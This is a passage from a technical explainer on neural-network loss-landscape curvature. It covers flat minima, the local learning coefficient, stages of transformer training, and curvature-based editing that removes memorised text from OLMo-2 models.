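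Some evidence does link flatness to generalisation. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines sharpness relative to the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Gauss-Newton term for a softmax classifier with cross-entropy. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this measure tracked generalisation across training methods, batch sizes and learning rates in ways that ordinary sharpness did not. However, the version the researchers could compute is not exactly invariant to rescaling, and both datasets are small.

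Whether flatness predicts generalisation therefore depends on how the networks being compared differ. The link is most plausible when they have the same architecture, data and methods for improving generalisation. The top eigenvalue of a single network is very weak evidence of how well it generalises.

### Do flat directions join the solutions?

If most directions are flat, solutions that look separate may belong to one large region of low loss. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun made a first test of this in 2016. They started two copies of a network from the same random weights and trained one with gradient descent and the other with stochastic gradient descent. At every step they measured the loss along the straight line between the copies. The loss was completely flat along this line, even as the copies moved apart. When the copies started from different random weights, the loss along the line also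 fell during training but was less flat.

Keskar and colleagues had described large and small batches as leading to different basins. The 2017 paper by Sagun and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, an image network, on the full CIFAR-10 training set, without momentum, dropout or batch normalisation:

1. Train for 25,000 steps with batches of 1,000 images.
2. Continue from those weights for another 25,000 steps with batches of 32 images, at the same learning rate.
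3. Measure the loss along the straight line between the two end points.

When the batch size changed, the loss jumped and the accuracy fell, but the network recovered and ended about one per cent more accurate than before. Extending the line between the small-batch and large-batch solutions past its end points appeared to confirm that the large-batch solution was sharper. These results fit Keskar's account, but the loss had no barrier along the line between the two solutions. Sagun and colleagues concluded that both solutions lay in the same basin, and that the difference in accuracy did not come from small batches finding another, wider one.

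They attributed the temporary jump to the outliers. Smaller batches add noise to the gradient, and the noise is largest along the steep directions, so the weights first move up the sides of the valley and then settle elsewhere on its floor.

They continued one run instead of training two networks separately because a loss barrier between separate runs can be an artefact of symmetry. Swapping two hidden neurons together with their weights leaves the function unchanged but moves the network to a different place in weight space. Swapping the weights in the two-weight model also leaves its output unchanged. The zero-loss curve joins the points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but halfway along the straight line between them the output is about 1.56 and the loss is 0.16.

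However, the second solution started from the first, so it is less surprising that they share a basin than it would be for two independent runs. The experiment shows, for one network on one dataset, that accuracy can improve without leaving the basin. Sagun and colleagues suggested that other solutions might be joined in the same way, up to symmetries such as swapped neurons. They cited a 2016 result by Freeman and Bruna that solutions are connected in ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

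Zero eigenvalues cannot show whether minima are connected, because they describe only the immediate surroundings of a point. In the two-weight model, every minimum has a flat direction, yet the minima form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path between the curves passes through a = 0, where the loss is 0.5. Cooper's theorem that the weights with zero loss form a surface of M − N dimensions also does not determine how many separate pieces the surface has.

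### Zero eigenvalues and unused weights

The Hessian alone does not support the third inference, that each near-zero eigenvalue marks a weight, or a combination of weights, that the network could do without. The losses x², x⁴ and 0, each a function of a single weight x, all have a minimum at x = 0. Their second derivatives there are 2, 0 and 0. The Hessian is therefore the same for x⁴ and the constant loss, although small changes to the weight raise the first loss slightly and have no effect on the second.

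The three losses differ in how far x can range while the loss stays within a given tolerance of its minimum. For a tolerance of 0.0001, this interval has width 0.02 for x² and 0.2 for x⁴. Dividing the tolerance by 16 makes the first interval a quarter as wide and the second half as wide. For the constant loss, the interval is the whole line at any tolerance.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, turns this rate of shrinking into a measure. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take the volume V(ε) of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it. For small ε,

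V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for x², 1/4 for x⁴ and 0 for an unused weight. It also equals the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance is halved.

If the loss is quadratic in all d weights, λ is d/2, whatever the curvatures. Both x² and 1,000x² give 1/2, so the coefficient does not measure sharpness. It does not change under smooth, invertible changes of variables, so the rescaling objection does not apply to it. In the two-weight model, it is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), because at each point the loss changes in only one of the two directions.

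The Hessian gives only a lower bound on λ, equal to half the number of nonzero eigenvalues. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example x² + y⁴ + z⁴. Its Hessian at the origin has one nonzero eigenvalue, so the bound is 1/2, but λ is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Two losses can also have the same Hessian and different values of λ. At the origin, every entry of the Hessian is zero for both x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y⁴, but λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

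The learning coefficient λ has a proven link to generalisation in Bayesian learning, which averages over many weight settings. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) cites Watanabe's result that the leading term of the generalisation error in this case is λ/n for n examples. The result does not cover ordinary training, in which gradient descent ends at a single weight setting.

### Estimating the coefficient

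Nobody can compute the volume V(ε) directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around the trained solution w*, using gradient steps with added random noise and a pull of strength γ back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at w*)

where β is 1/log n. Without the pull, the formula gives exactly 1/2 for x² and 1/4 for x⁴.

With the pull, a quadratic direction with eigenvalue h contributes

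½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

If nβ is 1,000 and γ is 100, an eigenvalue of 10 contributes 0.495, one of 0.1 contributes 0.25, and one of 0.0001 contributes 0.0005. All three count fully in theory because none is zero, but the estimate underweights the bulk by an amount that depends on γ.

This makes it hard to say how much information the estimate adds beyond the Hessian. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) also states that, near a trained network, any such estimate is a function of the Fisher information plus corrections. Only computing both the estimate and the Fisher information can show whether the corrections matter.

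*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an introduction to the method for AI safety researchers, lists further problems. The estimate depends on the settings of the random walk, and it can turn negative if the walk finds weights with a much lower loss.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the true coefficients are known. When they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower coefficients and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero.

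### Stages of transformer training

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate while training two small transformers and used its plateaus to divide training into stages. The first transformer was a two-layer language model with about three million weights. The researchers then looked for changes in what the model could do.

| Steps | What the language model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | which token usually follows the current one |
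| 900 to 6,500 | common sequences of several tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | attention to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting what followed it |
| after 17,000 | no significant change found |

The estimated coefficient fell during the third stage, so the model became simpler by this measure while it gained a new mechanism. Five runs from different random starts had the same first four stages.

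The second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. Hoogland and colleagues also measured this model's largest Hessian eigenvalue and trace, using *PyHessian*. These statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the coefficient was still rising.

This is evidence against using the top eigenvalue and the trace as markers of development, but not against using the whole spectrum. Both statistics depend mostly on the outliers, and Hoogland and colleagues did not track the density near zero, where unused weights would appear. They describe the two models as case studies and leave open whether changes in the coefficient cause the changes in behaviour.

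### Removing the low-curvature directions

Deleting a network's low-curvature directions is a direct test of whether it uses them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* with the OLMo-2 language models, whose training data is public. They used K-FAC to approximate the Fisher information of each weight matrix as a Kronecker product, similar to the one Wu, Zhu and colleagues used to explain the outliers.

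Each eigenvector of the product is one input direction paired with one output direction. Merullo and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as a sum of such pairs, kept the pairs with the highest curvature that together accounted for 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. In the model with seven billion weights, they edited two matrices in each of three layers.

They then prompted the model with the beginnings of passages it had memorised and counted how many it continued exactly. One set of passages came from the training data and the other was famous quotations. They compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method trained on examples of what the model should forget, and with an edit that deletes the smallest singular values of a weight matrix without using curvature. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text.

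| Seven-billion-weight model | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The model was therefore using the deleted directions. The edit also affected other abilities, to different degrees. The edited model's scores were 95 to 106 per cent of the original on logical reasoning, 93 to 99 per cent on questions whose answer was in the prompt, 74 to 86 per cent on questions that required recalling a fact, and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. In one word problem, it correctly worked out that three towns had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260.

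Accuracy fell most on facts that are rare in the training data. It fell by 78 per cent for naming a company's chief executive, but hardly changed for the most common kinds of fact.

These results can be reconciled with earlier findings that the loss of a memorised example is sharply curved, because the Hessian is an average over examples. Suppose that one of 1,000 examples has a curvature of 100 along a private direction in which the others have none, and that all 1,000 have a curvature of 1 along a shared direction. The averages are 0.1 and 1, so the private direction looks ten times flatter. Merullo and colleagues infer that directions with high average curvature matter for many inputs, and that flat ones can matter greatly for a few.

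They found the same division in a vision transformer they had trained on ImageNet with ten per cent of the labels wrong. The network gave the wrong label it had learned for 81.6 per cent of the mislabelled images before the edit and 3.5 per cent afterwards. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent.

The evidence that curvature in particular matters is weaker than the evidence that the flat directions are used. On the seven-billion-weight model, the singular-value edit did almost as well as the curvature edit, although on the one-billion-weight model it left more quotations intact (39.6 against 27.7 per cent). Merullo and colleagues also used memorised examples to choose which layers to edit. They do not claim to have erased the memories permanently, because further training tends to bring such material back. They also do not treat the damage to arithmetic as proof that the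 model had memorised its sums, since the flat directions could hold a precise mechanism that few inputs need.
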